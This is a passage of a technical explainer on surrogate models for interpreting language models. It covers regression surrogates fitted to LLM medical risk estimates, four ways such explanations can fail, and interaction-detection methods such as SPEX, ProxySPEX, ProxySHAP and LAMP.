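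Something similar could have happened in the medical study. Han and colleagues noticed that the language models' direct answers clustered around particular values, whereas the surrogates' predictions were smoother. They count the smoothness as an advantage, and it is one for a hospital that wants a cheap risk calculator. But the clusters are part of how GPT-4 behaves, so a surrogate that smooths them away is a less accurate account of the model.

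### Four ways an explanation can fail

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to the photographs. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, did not correct for the large number of places it searched. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI systems need similar scrutiny. It treats every explanation as a surrogate and asks investigators to state which questions the surrogate should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. In the cardiovascular experiment, the questions are the simulated patients' risks, the form is a weighted sum, and the measure is squared error.

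The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, each of which could affect the medical surrogates:

| Failure | How it could arise in the medical study | Tests that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | New patients or repeated queries would give different weights | Held-out patients, repeated fits |
| Misspecification | No weighted sum matches the language model closely | R² on held-out patients, pairwise terms |
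| Non-identifiability | Several sets of weights fit the answers equally well | Changing one variable at a time |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The weights are correct but describe something other than what readers take them to mean | Direct queries, realistic patients, randomised comparisons |

Statistical checks usually concentrate on the first failure. More data and narrower confidence intervals do nothing about the other three.

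### New patients

An investigator could fit the regression to 16,000 of the simulated patients and measure R² on the other 4,000. All ten answers about a patient have to stay in the same group, so that the regression isn't tested on patients used to fit it.

The regression in this study estimates 22 numbers from 20,000 patients, so it can overfit only slightly, and the held-out R² should be within 0.01 of the published one. Testing on held-out data matters much more for short masking experiments such as the Antarctica example, which had fewer masks than weights.

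The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, however. They appear to have been calculated as if the ten answers about each patient were independent, although all ten share any error the regression makes for that patient. In the worst case, the intervals should be about three times as wide ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). The interval for GPT-4's diabetes weight would widen only from 14.5–14.6 to 14.4–14.7, but its uric acid weight, 0.035, would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

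The prompt's wording is another source of variation. Han and colleagues say that their approach depends little on wording, unlike methods that ask a model to explain itself. But the sample prompts for each task follow a fixed template that allows only a number as the answer. A model allowed to work through the kidney calculation first might apply the 2021 formula and show no race effect. Fitting a second regression to the answers from reworded prompts would show how much the weights depend on the template.

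### Pairwise terms

The R² of 0.683 for the worst-fitting model leaves 32% of the variation unexplained. Some of this is noise, because the models' answers vary even though Han and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The sample answers to one stroke prompt are 14.1%, 8.2% and 5.2%. Han and colleagues collected ten answers per patient, so anyone with the published data can calculate the noise ceiling described earlier. The gap between that ceiling and the surrogate's R² is misspecification, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the residual risk and recommends reporting with every explanation.

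Adding interactions to the regression shows how much of that gap they account for. Twenty risk factors make 190 pairs, and 20,000 patients are enough to estimate a weight for each pair. If the held-out R² rises substantially, the additive regression was missing interactions. Otherwise, the investigator should try curved effects. The impossible risk of −11% suggests that curvature matters, because a model's estimates for healthy young people have to level off near zero.

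Another of the study's experiments shows what a surrogate can miss when it leaves out the interaction between a pair of features. Han and colleagues asked the models to estimate lung function and fitted separate regressions for men and women, which allowed the effect of race to differ by sex. GPT-4's estimate of forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out, was 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men. For women the difference was 0.162 litres, about twelve times as large. For the amount of air breathed out in the first second, the difference was larger for men (0.263 litres) than for women (0.074 litres).

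With equal numbers of men and women, a single additive regression would have reported a race effect on vital capacity of about 0.09 litres for everyone, roughly seven times the actual effect for men and half the actual effect for women. The kidney regression has only one race factor for both sexes, 1.153 for GPT-4, so the effect in GPT-4's answers could also differ by sex. The published answers are enough to check whether it does.

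Even when R² rises only slightly, a weight can be misleading for some patients. An interaction that affects few patients adds little to the overall variation, but it can reverse the effect of a risk factor for them.

### Changing one variable

The most direct way to test a weight is to change one variable and query the target again. In the kidney experiment, the investigator would send the same prompt twice, first with "White" and then with "Black", and divide the second answer by the first. Repeating this for many patients gives the average effect of race and how much it varies. This test requires no regression and avoids the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP values.

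The average would probably be close to the published factor. Han and colleagues drew each variable at random and independently of the others, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments. Black and White simulated patients therefore have the same ages and creatinine levels on average, so any average difference between their estimates must come from the race given in the prompt, even if the rest of the formula is wrong. It is well supported that GPT-4 and Claude gave higher kidney function estimates for the average Black simulated patient with this prompt, but we can't conclude that race raises a particular patient's estimate by 15%, because nobody has measured how much the effect varies between patients.

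Independent sampling also prevents most non-identifiability. Han and colleagues calculated total cholesterol from three other blood fats instead of sampling it independently, so they left it out of the main regression. If they had included it, infinitely many sets of weights would have fitted equally well, as with the diagnosis and the tablets in the earlier clinic example.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how extra queries can rule out some of the explanations that fit. Two components in a system each copy its input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that mentions only the first component predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only the second. If an investigator forces the first component to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only the second component wrongly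 predicts 0. Adding queries can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it.

Changing a variable also forces the investigator to check the prompt's wording, which can reveal a mislabeled variable that no measure of fit would detect. The regression for GPT-4 gives "anti-hypertensive treatment" a weight of 9.0 points, but the sample prompts mention hypertension, not its treatment. If the other prompts did the same, the weight measures GPT-4's response to a diagnosis rather than to treatment.

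Han and colleagues describe the weights as knowledge encoded in the model. GPT-4 may have memorised the 2009 formula, or it may have absorbed a looser association from medical texts. Both would produce a race factor near 1.15, so choosing between them requires evidence from inside the model, however many prompts the investigator sends.

No one can now run this test on the original models through the companies' own services, because those models have been retired. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies, and says it preserves the weights and hopes to make old models available again. A repeat with newer Claude models would differ slightly, because their interface no longer lets users set the temperature to zero. The investigator would have to average several answers per prompt to reduce noise.

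### Realistic patients

For yes-or-no variables, Han and colleagues gave each value to half of the simulated patients. Half therefore have chronic kidney disease and half have atrial fibrillation, compared with 1% for each condition in UK Biobank. About 3% of the simulated patients have no diabetes, hypertension, abnormal blood fats, atrial fibrillation or kidney disease. At least 62% of the people in UK Biobank have none of the corresponding entries.

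The surrogate's R² therefore measures how well it matches GPT-4 on very sick people, much as an R² from random masks measures the match on texts with half their words missing. If GPT-4 adds more risk for diabetes when patients already have other conditions, the weight of 14.6 points will be too high for a typical person whose only condition is diabetes. The independent draws also create odd patients, such as people with diabetes whose blood sugar is normal.

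This design included enough patients with rare conditions to estimate the weights of those conditions. It also avoided using real records, which raise privacy concerns and may have been in the models' training data. Realistic patients, even invented ones, would have brought back the correlations between risk factors that make weights ambiguous. A sensible compromise is to fit the surrogate to patients whose risk factors are drawn independently and test it on realistic ones.

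Part of this test is possible with the published data. About 625 of the 20,000 simulated patients should have none of the five conditions, and an investigator could compare the surrogate's predictions with the models' answers for those patients alone. The sample prompt that produced 9.5% described a patient with only one of the five conditions, for whom the GPT-4 surrogate predicted about 20%. If the surrogate overestimates similarly for most of the healthier patients, its weights are a poor guide to how GPT-4 would assess the general population.

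### A system that knows nothing

The salmon experiment worked because everyone knew that the fish was dead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same kind of check for AI: run the whole analysis on a system that lacks the ability in question and see whether it still produces an explanation. If an investigator does this with $B$ randomised systems, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised systems that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

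With 20 randomised systems, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so the test need not be expensive.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Comparing the probes only with chance would have overstated how much their accuracy depended on BERT's training.

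Nobody outside OpenAI could randomise GPT-4's weights, and a language model with random weights would produce gibberish instead of a risk estimate. Shuffling the answers among the patients is easy, but it makes the test too lenient, because a regression on shuffled answers would have an R² of about 0.001 and almost any systematic behaviour would give a higher one.

A harder comparison uses a rule that requires no medical knowledge. The prompt lists six conditions, each introduced by "with" or "without", and the rule adds 8.9 points for each condition marked "with". A model following this rule would reproduce about 85% of the variation that the GPT-4 regression attributes to those conditions. A high R² is therefore possible even if a model's estimates reflect little medical knowledge of any of them.

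An investigator could test this possibility by adding an invented disease to the prompt and measuring its weight. If adding the disease raises the estimate by about seven points, GPT-4's weight of 7.0 for atrial fibrillation is no evidence of what it knows about atrial fibrillation. If the invented disease gets a weight near zero, the medical weights are much more likely to reflect the specific conditions in the prompt.

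## Surrogates that keep interactions

The best additive surrogate of a masked text goes wrong only because it has no terms for interactions, so the obvious remedy is to add them. For "never fails", one extra term is enough, since $-a - b + 3ab$ matches the target on all four masks. In a longer text, the hard part is finding out which terms to add, because the number of possible interactions of order $d$ among $n$ features grows roughly as $n^d$:

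| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| 98 | 4,753 | 152,096 | 68 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8 trillion |

A regression with a weight for every pair is manageable for a few dozen features. With a weight for every triple among 1,000 features, it would have 166 million weights, and estimating them would take more queries than any investigator could run.

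Several *interaction indices* assign a number to a set of features, much as the Shapley value assigns one to a single feature. They differ mainly in how they average over contexts. "Never" and "fails" have an interaction of 3 on their own, but the surrounding words in a full review can change this number. The Banzhaf interaction index averages it over all contexts equally, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap instead fit the best surrogate that contains all interactions up to a chosen order. Anyone who has the target's Fourier coefficients can convert them into any of these indices, so Kang and colleagues looked for a way to find the large coefficients without testing every set of features.

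### Do only a few interactions matter?

Their method, SPEX, relies on *sparsity*, meaning that nearly all possible interactions have a negligible effect. Recent measurements support this for short inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions are enough to closely reconstruct language models' outputs on every possible mask. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero. But researchers can try every mask only when there are few features, so for long documents sparsity is an extrapolation.

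*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which theory predicts sparsity. For example, very large interactions must have almost no effect, and the model's average output must fall steadily as more of the input is removed. "Never fails" breaks the second condition, because its average score falls from 1 with both words to −1 with one word, then rises to 0 with neither. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the interactions in a text with negations may still be sparse.

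That paper counts AND and OR interactions, whereas SPEX counts parity terms. If a target requires all of $k$ sentences, a single AND term describes it exactly, but its Fourier expansion has $2^k$ terms, which is 8 for three sentences and 1,024 for ten. Evidence of sparsity in one form therefore carries over to the other only if the important interactions each involve few sentences.

Kang and colleagues chose parity terms because they are less sensitive to noise than AND terms. An AND coefficient of order $k$ is computed by adding and subtracting $2^k$ individual scores, so it accumulates the random errors of all of them. An earlier algorithm that searched for AND terms failed in practice because of this. The coefficient of a parity term, called a Fourier coefficient, is an average over all the masks, so random errors mostly cancel.

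### How SPEX finds the important terms

SPEX turns the search into a problem that communications engineers have already solved, which is recovering a short message from a noisy signal.

SPEX first sorts the target's coefficients into bins. It chooses masks in groups of 256 so that a Fourier transform of each group's scores gives 256 sums, one per bin. Each coefficient contributes to exactly one of these sums, effectively at random. If 100 coefficients matter, each has about a 68% chance of being the only important one in its bin. SPEX uses three independent groupings, which raises the chance of this happening at least once to about 97%.

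When a bin has one important coefficient, its value shows the coefficient's size but not which features it belongs to. To identify them, SPEX queries the group again with a chosen set of features flipped, so masks that kept a flipped feature now remove it and vice versa. The coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the flipped features. Suppose a bin holds only the coefficient for "never" and "fails", which is 0.75. Flipping "never" changes it to −0.75, while flipping "her", or "never" and "fails" together, leaves it at 0.75.

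Flipping each feature in turn would identify the interaction, but 900 features would require 900 repetitions. SPEX needs only 50 because it chooses which sets of features to flip using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code in digital communications. The code's decoder recovers the interaction's features from the resulting pattern of signs, much as it would correct a garbled message. Small coefficients in the same bin can make some of the signs wrong. At the paper's settings, basic decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the number of features in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so an interaction of three features can be recovered despite two wrong signs.

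SPEX then subtracts each decoded coefficient from its bins in all three groupings. This may leave another coefficient alone in a bin, so SPEX repeats the decoding and subtraction until it finds no more coefficients. The surrogate is the sum of the decoded terms.

The number of queries is the number of groupings (3) times the number of masks (256) times the number of repetitions, including the one without flips. For 900 features this gives $3 \times 256 \times 51 = 39{,}168$. For 100 features it is still 31,488, because the number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Below 15 features, trying every mask takes fewer queries.

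### How much better the fit is

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a set of questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage. The target for the reviews was DistilBERT, a small classifier, and the target for the questions was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two. This is the average R² on new random masks for some of the input lengths:

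| Input | SPEX | Best additive surrogate | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

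The result for short HotpotQA inputs is the most informative. These inputs have so few sentences that there were about as many queries as possible masks, so the additive surrogate's 0.38 can't be due to a lack of data. It is also close to the ceiling of 0.43 calculated earlier for a target that needs three sentences to be present together.

SPEX's advantage shrinks on long inputs, where it also leaves much more unexplained. On DROP, it never exceeds 0.67 at any length. Either many small interactions add up to a large effect, or SPEX misses some large ones. Both possibilities would be a problem for a method that relies on sparsity. DROP is also the kind of task where people would most like to know how a model reached its answer.

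SPEX also has no clear advantage when it is feasible to list every interaction. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a simpler regression that included every pair and triple of sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX, so the regression is the sensible choice for inputs of that size.

Kang and colleagues say that SPEX scales to about 1,000 features. They tested it on reviews of up to 2,047 words, where it had an R² of 0.71. But DistilBERT can read only 512 tokens at a time. Unless the researchers split up the longest reviews, most of their words could not have affected the score, and a sparse surrogate can easily ignore such words. The long DROP passages, where the improvement was from 0.48 to 0.55, are better evidence of scale.

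HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, which form 341,376 possible triples, the strongest triple SPEX found was exactly the three labelled sentences. This is an impressive search result but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the labels identify the sentences that support the correct answer, and Llama could have relied on others. Kang and colleagues also gathered direct evidence about the target by using each surrogate to choose which features to remove, then measuring how much the target's score changed. On long inputs, removing the features chosen with SPEX changed the score more than removing those chosen with additive surrogates.

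The best example of a useful interaction comes from GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, leaving no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever".

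Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a test of these two explanations in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. The model had apparently recognised the wording of the famous problem and given the famous answer. Replacing four words is a bigger change than replacing fewer, so a stricter test would also try other sets of four. Even so, the interaction led to a correct prediction that the researchers could check without the surrogate.

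### How SHAP can score below zero

An R² of −6.77 looks like a software error, but as with the −0.64 for "never fails", it can happen even if every Shapley value is correct. The cause is that the values have to add up to the difference between the full and empty scores. Suppose the full text scores 4 and the empty text scores 0. With a random half of the words present, the SHAP surrogate then predicts 2 on average. But if the target needs most of the text before its score rises, half-masked texts might score only 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if the surrogate tracked every difference between the masked texts perfectly, it would be too high by 1 each time, and

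$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1^2}{0.3^2} \approx -10$$

Long texts are especially prone to this problem, because random masks all remove close to half of the words, so the scores may vary little. Errors in estimating hundreds of Shapley values from a limited number of masks can lower R² further.

A negative R² therefore means that adding up the Shapley values is a bad way to predict how the target responds to masked text, though the values themselves may still be correct.

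Adding interactions doesn't necessarily help if the fit keeps the Shapley weighting. On HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Shap with all pairwise interactions had an R² of −19.14, while Faith-Banzhaf, which has the same terms but weights every mask equally, had 0.63. A surrogate meant to predict the effects of random masks should therefore be fit to random masks.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries for one input is too many for most purposes. Butler and colleagues reduced the number about tenfold with ProxySPEX. It relies on a further regularity they call *hierarchy*, which means that large interactions usually contain smaller important ones. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large joint coefficient, the pair "never" and "fails" probably does too.

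To measure hierarchy, they list the interactions $T_1, \dots, T_k$ with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients, remove one feature at a time from each, and check whether the smaller set is also on the list. If $h(T)$ is the share of the features in $T$ that pass this check, the measure is the average of $h$ over the list:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{h(T_1) + h(T_2) + \dots + h(T_k)}{k}$$

DSR stands for direct subset rate. Suppose the four largest coefficients are the constant, feature 1, feature 2, and the pair of features 1 and 3. The constant counts as 1 by convention, and each single feature counts as 1 because removing it leaves the constant, which is on the list. The pair counts as one half because feature 1 is on the list but feature 3 isn't. The rate is the average, $3.5/4$, or 87.5%.

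Butler and colleagues found hierarchy rates consistently above 80% on film reviews and captioned images. Some of this follows from the arithmetic of parity terms. A target that needs all of three sentences has eight Fourier coefficients, each 1/8 in size, so its hierarchy is perfect. Exclusive-or is the exception, with a large coefficient for the pair and none for either feature alone. A high rate therefore suggests that the models mostly combined features in AND-like or OR-like ways. The test used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Neither generates text, so the evidence that chatbots have the same hierarchy is indirect.

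ProxySPEX scores random masks and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. A decision tree divides the masks by whether they keep a certain feature, divides each group again by another feature, and so on, then predicts a score at the end of each branch. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. The algorithm always chooses the split that reduces the error most. This works well with hierarchy, because a feature's individual effect makes it worth splitting on, and the next split can then pick up the interaction. With exclusive-or, no first split reduces the error, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the right features. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten fifth-order interactions and no smaller ones.

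The next step converts the trees into Fourier terms. At every split, the average of the two branches gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. Take a tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails":

| Branch | Score without "fails" | Score with "fails" | Fourier form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" kept | −1 | 1 | $0 + 1\,s_b$ |
| "never" removed | 0 | −1 | $-0.5 - 0.5\,s_b$ |

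Averaging the two branches gives a constant of −0.25 and a coefficient of 0.25 on $s_b$. Taking half their difference gives coefficients of 0.25 on $s_a$ and 0.75 on $s_a s_b$. These values exactly match the expansion of the target given earlier.

Boosted trees can contain very many Fourier terms, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough to match the R² of the full set on the film reviews and captioned images. An optional last step refits the weights of the remaining terms to the original scores. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) warn in *SurrogateSHAP* that dropping terms can reduce fidelity when higher-order interactions matter. Their method for crediting contributors of training images keeps the full trees.

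Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's on average, and it kept improving with more masks after LASSO's had levelled off. ProxySPEX reduces running time less than it reduces the number of queries, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP. The speedup should grow with larger target models, where queries take up most of the time.

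Modelling interactions isn't always worth the extra queries. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the components of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for solving maths problems. An additive method with 300 evaluations found components about as important as those ProxySPEX found with 500, even though the additive method searched the whole model and ProxySPEX searched only three layers. Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 evaluations for similar searches, so this comparison is little evidence of how well ProxySPEX can perform at its best. But if someone only needs the five most important features, an additive surrogate may find them despite its poor fit.

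### ProxySHAP

The interactions that ProxySPEX reports belong to the trees. If the trees are wrong about the target, so are the interactions. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, try to correct this error with a method called ProxySHAP. It uses the fact that interaction indices are linear, so the index of a sum is the sum of the indices. For a target $f$, trees $g$ and a set of features $S$,

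$$\phi_S(f) = \phi_S(g) + \phi_S(f - g)$$

If the trees give "never fails" an interaction of 2.6 and the true value is 3, the interaction in the leftover errors $f - g$ must be 0.4.

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly. Every branch of a tree ends in a rule such as "add 0.3 if the mask keeps 'never' and removes 'acting'". ProxySHAP uses a formula to find the interactions within each rule, then adds them up over all the branches. ProxySPEX's conversion can produce up to $4^d$ terms for a tree of depth $d$, or 65,536 for a depth of 8, while ProxySHAP's time per interaction grows only in proportion to the size of the trees. In most of the tests, ProxySHAP was from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast, and it doesn't have to drop small terms.

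ProxySHAP has to estimate the second part from the masks already scored. It multiplies the trees' error on each mask by a positive or negative weight that depends on the interaction, then averages the results. If every possible mask were scored, this correction would make the answer exact.

With fewer masks, the correction can be very noisy. Suppose there are 100 features and we want the Shapley interaction of "never" and "fails". This depends partly on the score of the mask that keeps only these two words. ProxySHAP's usual sampling first picks how many features to keep and then which ones, so each draw has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing this mask. If the mask is drawn, the estimator multiplies the trees' error on it by 5,050 to make up for its rarity. For a triple, the corresponding factor is about 167,000. A few rare masks can therefore dominate the estimate.

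Thies and colleagues prove that, for interactions of order $k \ge 2$ estimated from $m$ independent masks, the variance is at most proportional to

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}$$

Ignoring constants, this is $20/m$ for pairs among 20 features and $10{,}000/m$ for triples among 100, so the triples need about 500 times as many masks for the same precision. In their experiments, the correction helped with pairs among as many as 90 features with enough masks, but it made triples less accurate above about 30 features. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. Otherwise, the trees' uncorrected interactions are usually more accurate.

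ProxySHAP was compared with earlier methods on 54 datasets, using the squared error of the estimated interactions relative to their exact values. Some version of ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exceptions were pairwise interactions among roughly 30 features, estimated from many masks, where a regression with a term for every pair sometimes had lower error.

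These results are much weaker evidence about language models than the number of datasets suggests. Of the 54 datasets, 46 are tabular, five contain images and two contain molecules. The only text dataset consists of film reviews with 14 features, classified by DistilBERT. In 24 of the tabular datasets, including all those with more than 1,000 features, the target was a set of boosted trees, which should be easy for other boosted trees to approximate. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and point out that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of targets. They also gave ProxySPEX the same default tree settings as ProxySHAP, although Butler and colleagues tune the trees for each input.

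In a separate test on CLIP, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words as features, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX for the same number of queries. The correction didn't improve ProxySHAP's explanations and made the calculation take about ten times as long.

### The price of the extra terms

Even the cheaper methods need thousands of queries for each input. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features and 6,900 to 27,700 for 400. In the earlier experiment with LIME and GPT-4o, a query cost about a fifth of a cent. At that price, explaining one answer from 100 features would cost about $63 with SPEX and $3 to $11 with ProxySPEX. That may be acceptable for investigating a serious failure, but not for explaining every answer.

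The results are also hard to read. A surrogate with 200 terms is much smaller than the full Fourier expansion, but still too large to understand at a glance. The effect of removing one word depends on every term that contains it, and parity terms are awkward to interpret. Converting them into AND terms helps with small interactions, as in $-a - b + 3ab$, but one fifth-order parity term can turn into 32 AND terms.

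In practice, people will look at the few strongest interactions. These form a smaller surrogate with a lower R², and Butler and colleagues' curves show R² rising steadily with more terms. If a figure shows five interactions, the R² beside it should be for those five, not for the 200 they came from.

Keeping interactions also doesn't address the choice of inputs. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both replaced missing words with a placeholder and measured R² on half-masked texts, so the earlier doubts about such inputs apply here.

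The target models in this research are small or old. Kang and colleagues report R² for DistilBERT and the 3-billion-parameter Llama. For their question-answering tests, Butler and colleagues name Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text and one with 3 billion in the appendix. GPT-4o mini appears only in the trolley example, without an R². None of the papers that introduced SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP reports an R² for a model near the current frontier. More capable models may combine more facts at once, which would make their interactions larger and more numerous, so sparsity and hierarchy need to be tested again on those models.

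Such tests will take more queries when a service returns only text. SPEX and ProxySPEX need a numerical score for every mask, and Kang and colleagues could get one from GPT-4o mini because its interface returned the probabilities of "True" and "False". Without probabilities, an investigator would have to average several answers per mask. Ten answers for each of 5,000 masks would mean 50,000 queries to explain a single output.

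## Restricting the surrogate to steps with few inputs

Finding interactions takes a lot of computation because a prompt has so many features. An investigator can narrow the search by looking for a step in the task where the answer depends on only a few inputs. For example, a bank might use a language model to turn a loan applicant's letter into a short form, then use it again to turn the form into a risk score. The letter has hundreds of words but the form has perhaps five entries, so the investigator fits a surrogate to the scoring step alone. This step is suitable because its inputs have names, the investigator can set them freely, and its output is a number.

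With so few inputs, the investigator can try every combination. The costs below again assume about a fifth of a cent per query:

| Yes/no inputs | Queries to try every combination | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 cents |
| 10 | 1,024 | $2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $2,100 |

A full table captures every interaction. A function of five binary inputs has 32 Fourier coefficients, and the table's 32 scores determine all of them exactly. The investigator doesn't have to assume sparsity or hierarchy, and exclusive-or is no harder to capture than a sum.

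The number of queries grows quickly if inputs have more than two values. Five inputs with three values each need 243 queries, and with ten values each they need 100,000. Han and colleagues' kidney experiment had only four inputs, but two of them, age and creatinine, were continuous. To tabulate such a step, the investigator would have to group ages into a few bands, and the table would not show what happens within a band. Averaging ten answers per combination to reduce noise also multiplies the number of queries by ten, which is trivial for five inputs but not for twenty.

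### A table with all 32 rows

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) filled in a complete table for an *agent*, a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps and can use tools. The five inputs were components that Liu could switch on or off: planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The output was the agent's average score on 100 HotpotQA questions, so each row required 100 agent runs instead of one query.

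With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, an additive surrogate had an R² of 0.92 on this table. Most of that comes from the tool use component, since the average score was 0.204 with it and 0.043 without it. The table also contains effects that an additive surrogate can't represent. Adding the reflection prompt to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, but adding it to tool use and structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271.

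Those four scores come from a single run. When Liu repeated some of the rows with ten random seeds, reflection lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193 without structured reasoning and raised it only from 0.215 to 0.220 with structured reasoning. The interaction shrank from 0.126 to 0.045, and the benefit of reflection with structured reasoning almost disappeared. So a full table may contain interactions that are only noise, along with all the real ones.

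Adding a term for every pair of components raised R² from 0.92 to 0.94 on the table itself. But when Liu predicted each row from the other 31, R² was 0.87 without the pair terms and 0.75 with them. Liu concludes that the effects of the components are mostly additive. The drop may instead have occurred because 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate the pair terms well.

A table also applies to only one model. Adding reflection to tool use raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama from 0.369 to 0.441, but it lowered the smaller model's score. A bank that upgrades its language model therefore needs a new table.

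### LAMP: asking the model for its factors

Many tasks don't come with a short list of inputs. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, get one from the language model itself. Their method, the local attribution mapping probe, has four steps:

1. Ask the model for the probability that, say, a film review is positive, along with five factors behind its answer and an importance weight for each. Repeat this ten times to get 50 factors, many of them duplicates.
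2. Ask the model to merge the 50 factors into five, and then to weight those five.
3. Change the weights at random, send them back with the review and the five factors, and ask for a new probability. Do this 50 times.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the probability from the weights.

Suppose the model gives "good lead actor" a weight of 0.3 and puts the probability of a positive review at 0.20. If raising the weight to 0.4 raises the probability to 0.23, the surrogate's coefficient for this factor is about $0.03/0.1 = 0.3$.

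The weights can take any value, so a table can't list every combination. A linear surrogate can only be accurate near the original weights, and the investigator has to choose how far to move them. The changes must be small enough that the relationship stays close to linear, but large enough that random variation in the answers doesn't hide their effect.

To balance the two errors, let $\delta$ be the largest change to any weight, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes, each drawn evenly between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Near the original weights $w_0$, the model's probability is approximately

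$$\Phi(w_0 + \Delta) \approx \Phi(w_0) + \nabla\Phi \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{T} H \Delta$$

where $\nabla\Phi$ contains the slopes and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. A linear surrogate can match everything except the last term. Each change has a variance of $\delta^2/3$, so the last term averages $\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\delta^2/6$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. The squared error from curvature is therefore $\mathrm{tr}(H)^2\delta^4/36$. Chen, Ko and colleagues replace $\mathrm{tr}(H)^2$ with $\|H\|^2$, the sum of all the squared entries.

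For the noise, imagine $n$ answers spread evenly over a box that extends a distance of 1 from the original weights in each of $d$ dimensions, one per factor. About $n\delta^d$ of them lie within $\delta$ of the original on every weight. If a single answer has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of the answers that remain has a variance of $\sigma^2/(n\delta^d)$. The total expected error is

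$$E(\delta) = \frac{\|H\|^2\,\delta^4}{36} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^{d}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\|H\|^2\delta^3/9 = d\sigma^2/(n\delta^{d+1})$, so the best radius is

$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9\,d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\|H\|^2}\right)^{1/(d+4)}$$

Stronger curvature calls for a smaller radius, and more noise calls for a larger one. Here are the results for 50 samples, a noise variance of 0.01 and a squared curvature norm $\|H\|^2$ of 1:

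| Factors | Best radius | Error from curvature | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

These are squared errors, so the typical error is about 8 percentage points with five factors and 16 with 50. With 50 factors, the investigator can't avoid the curvature by shrinking the radius, because halving it would keep only one sample in $2^{50}$ (about a million billion).

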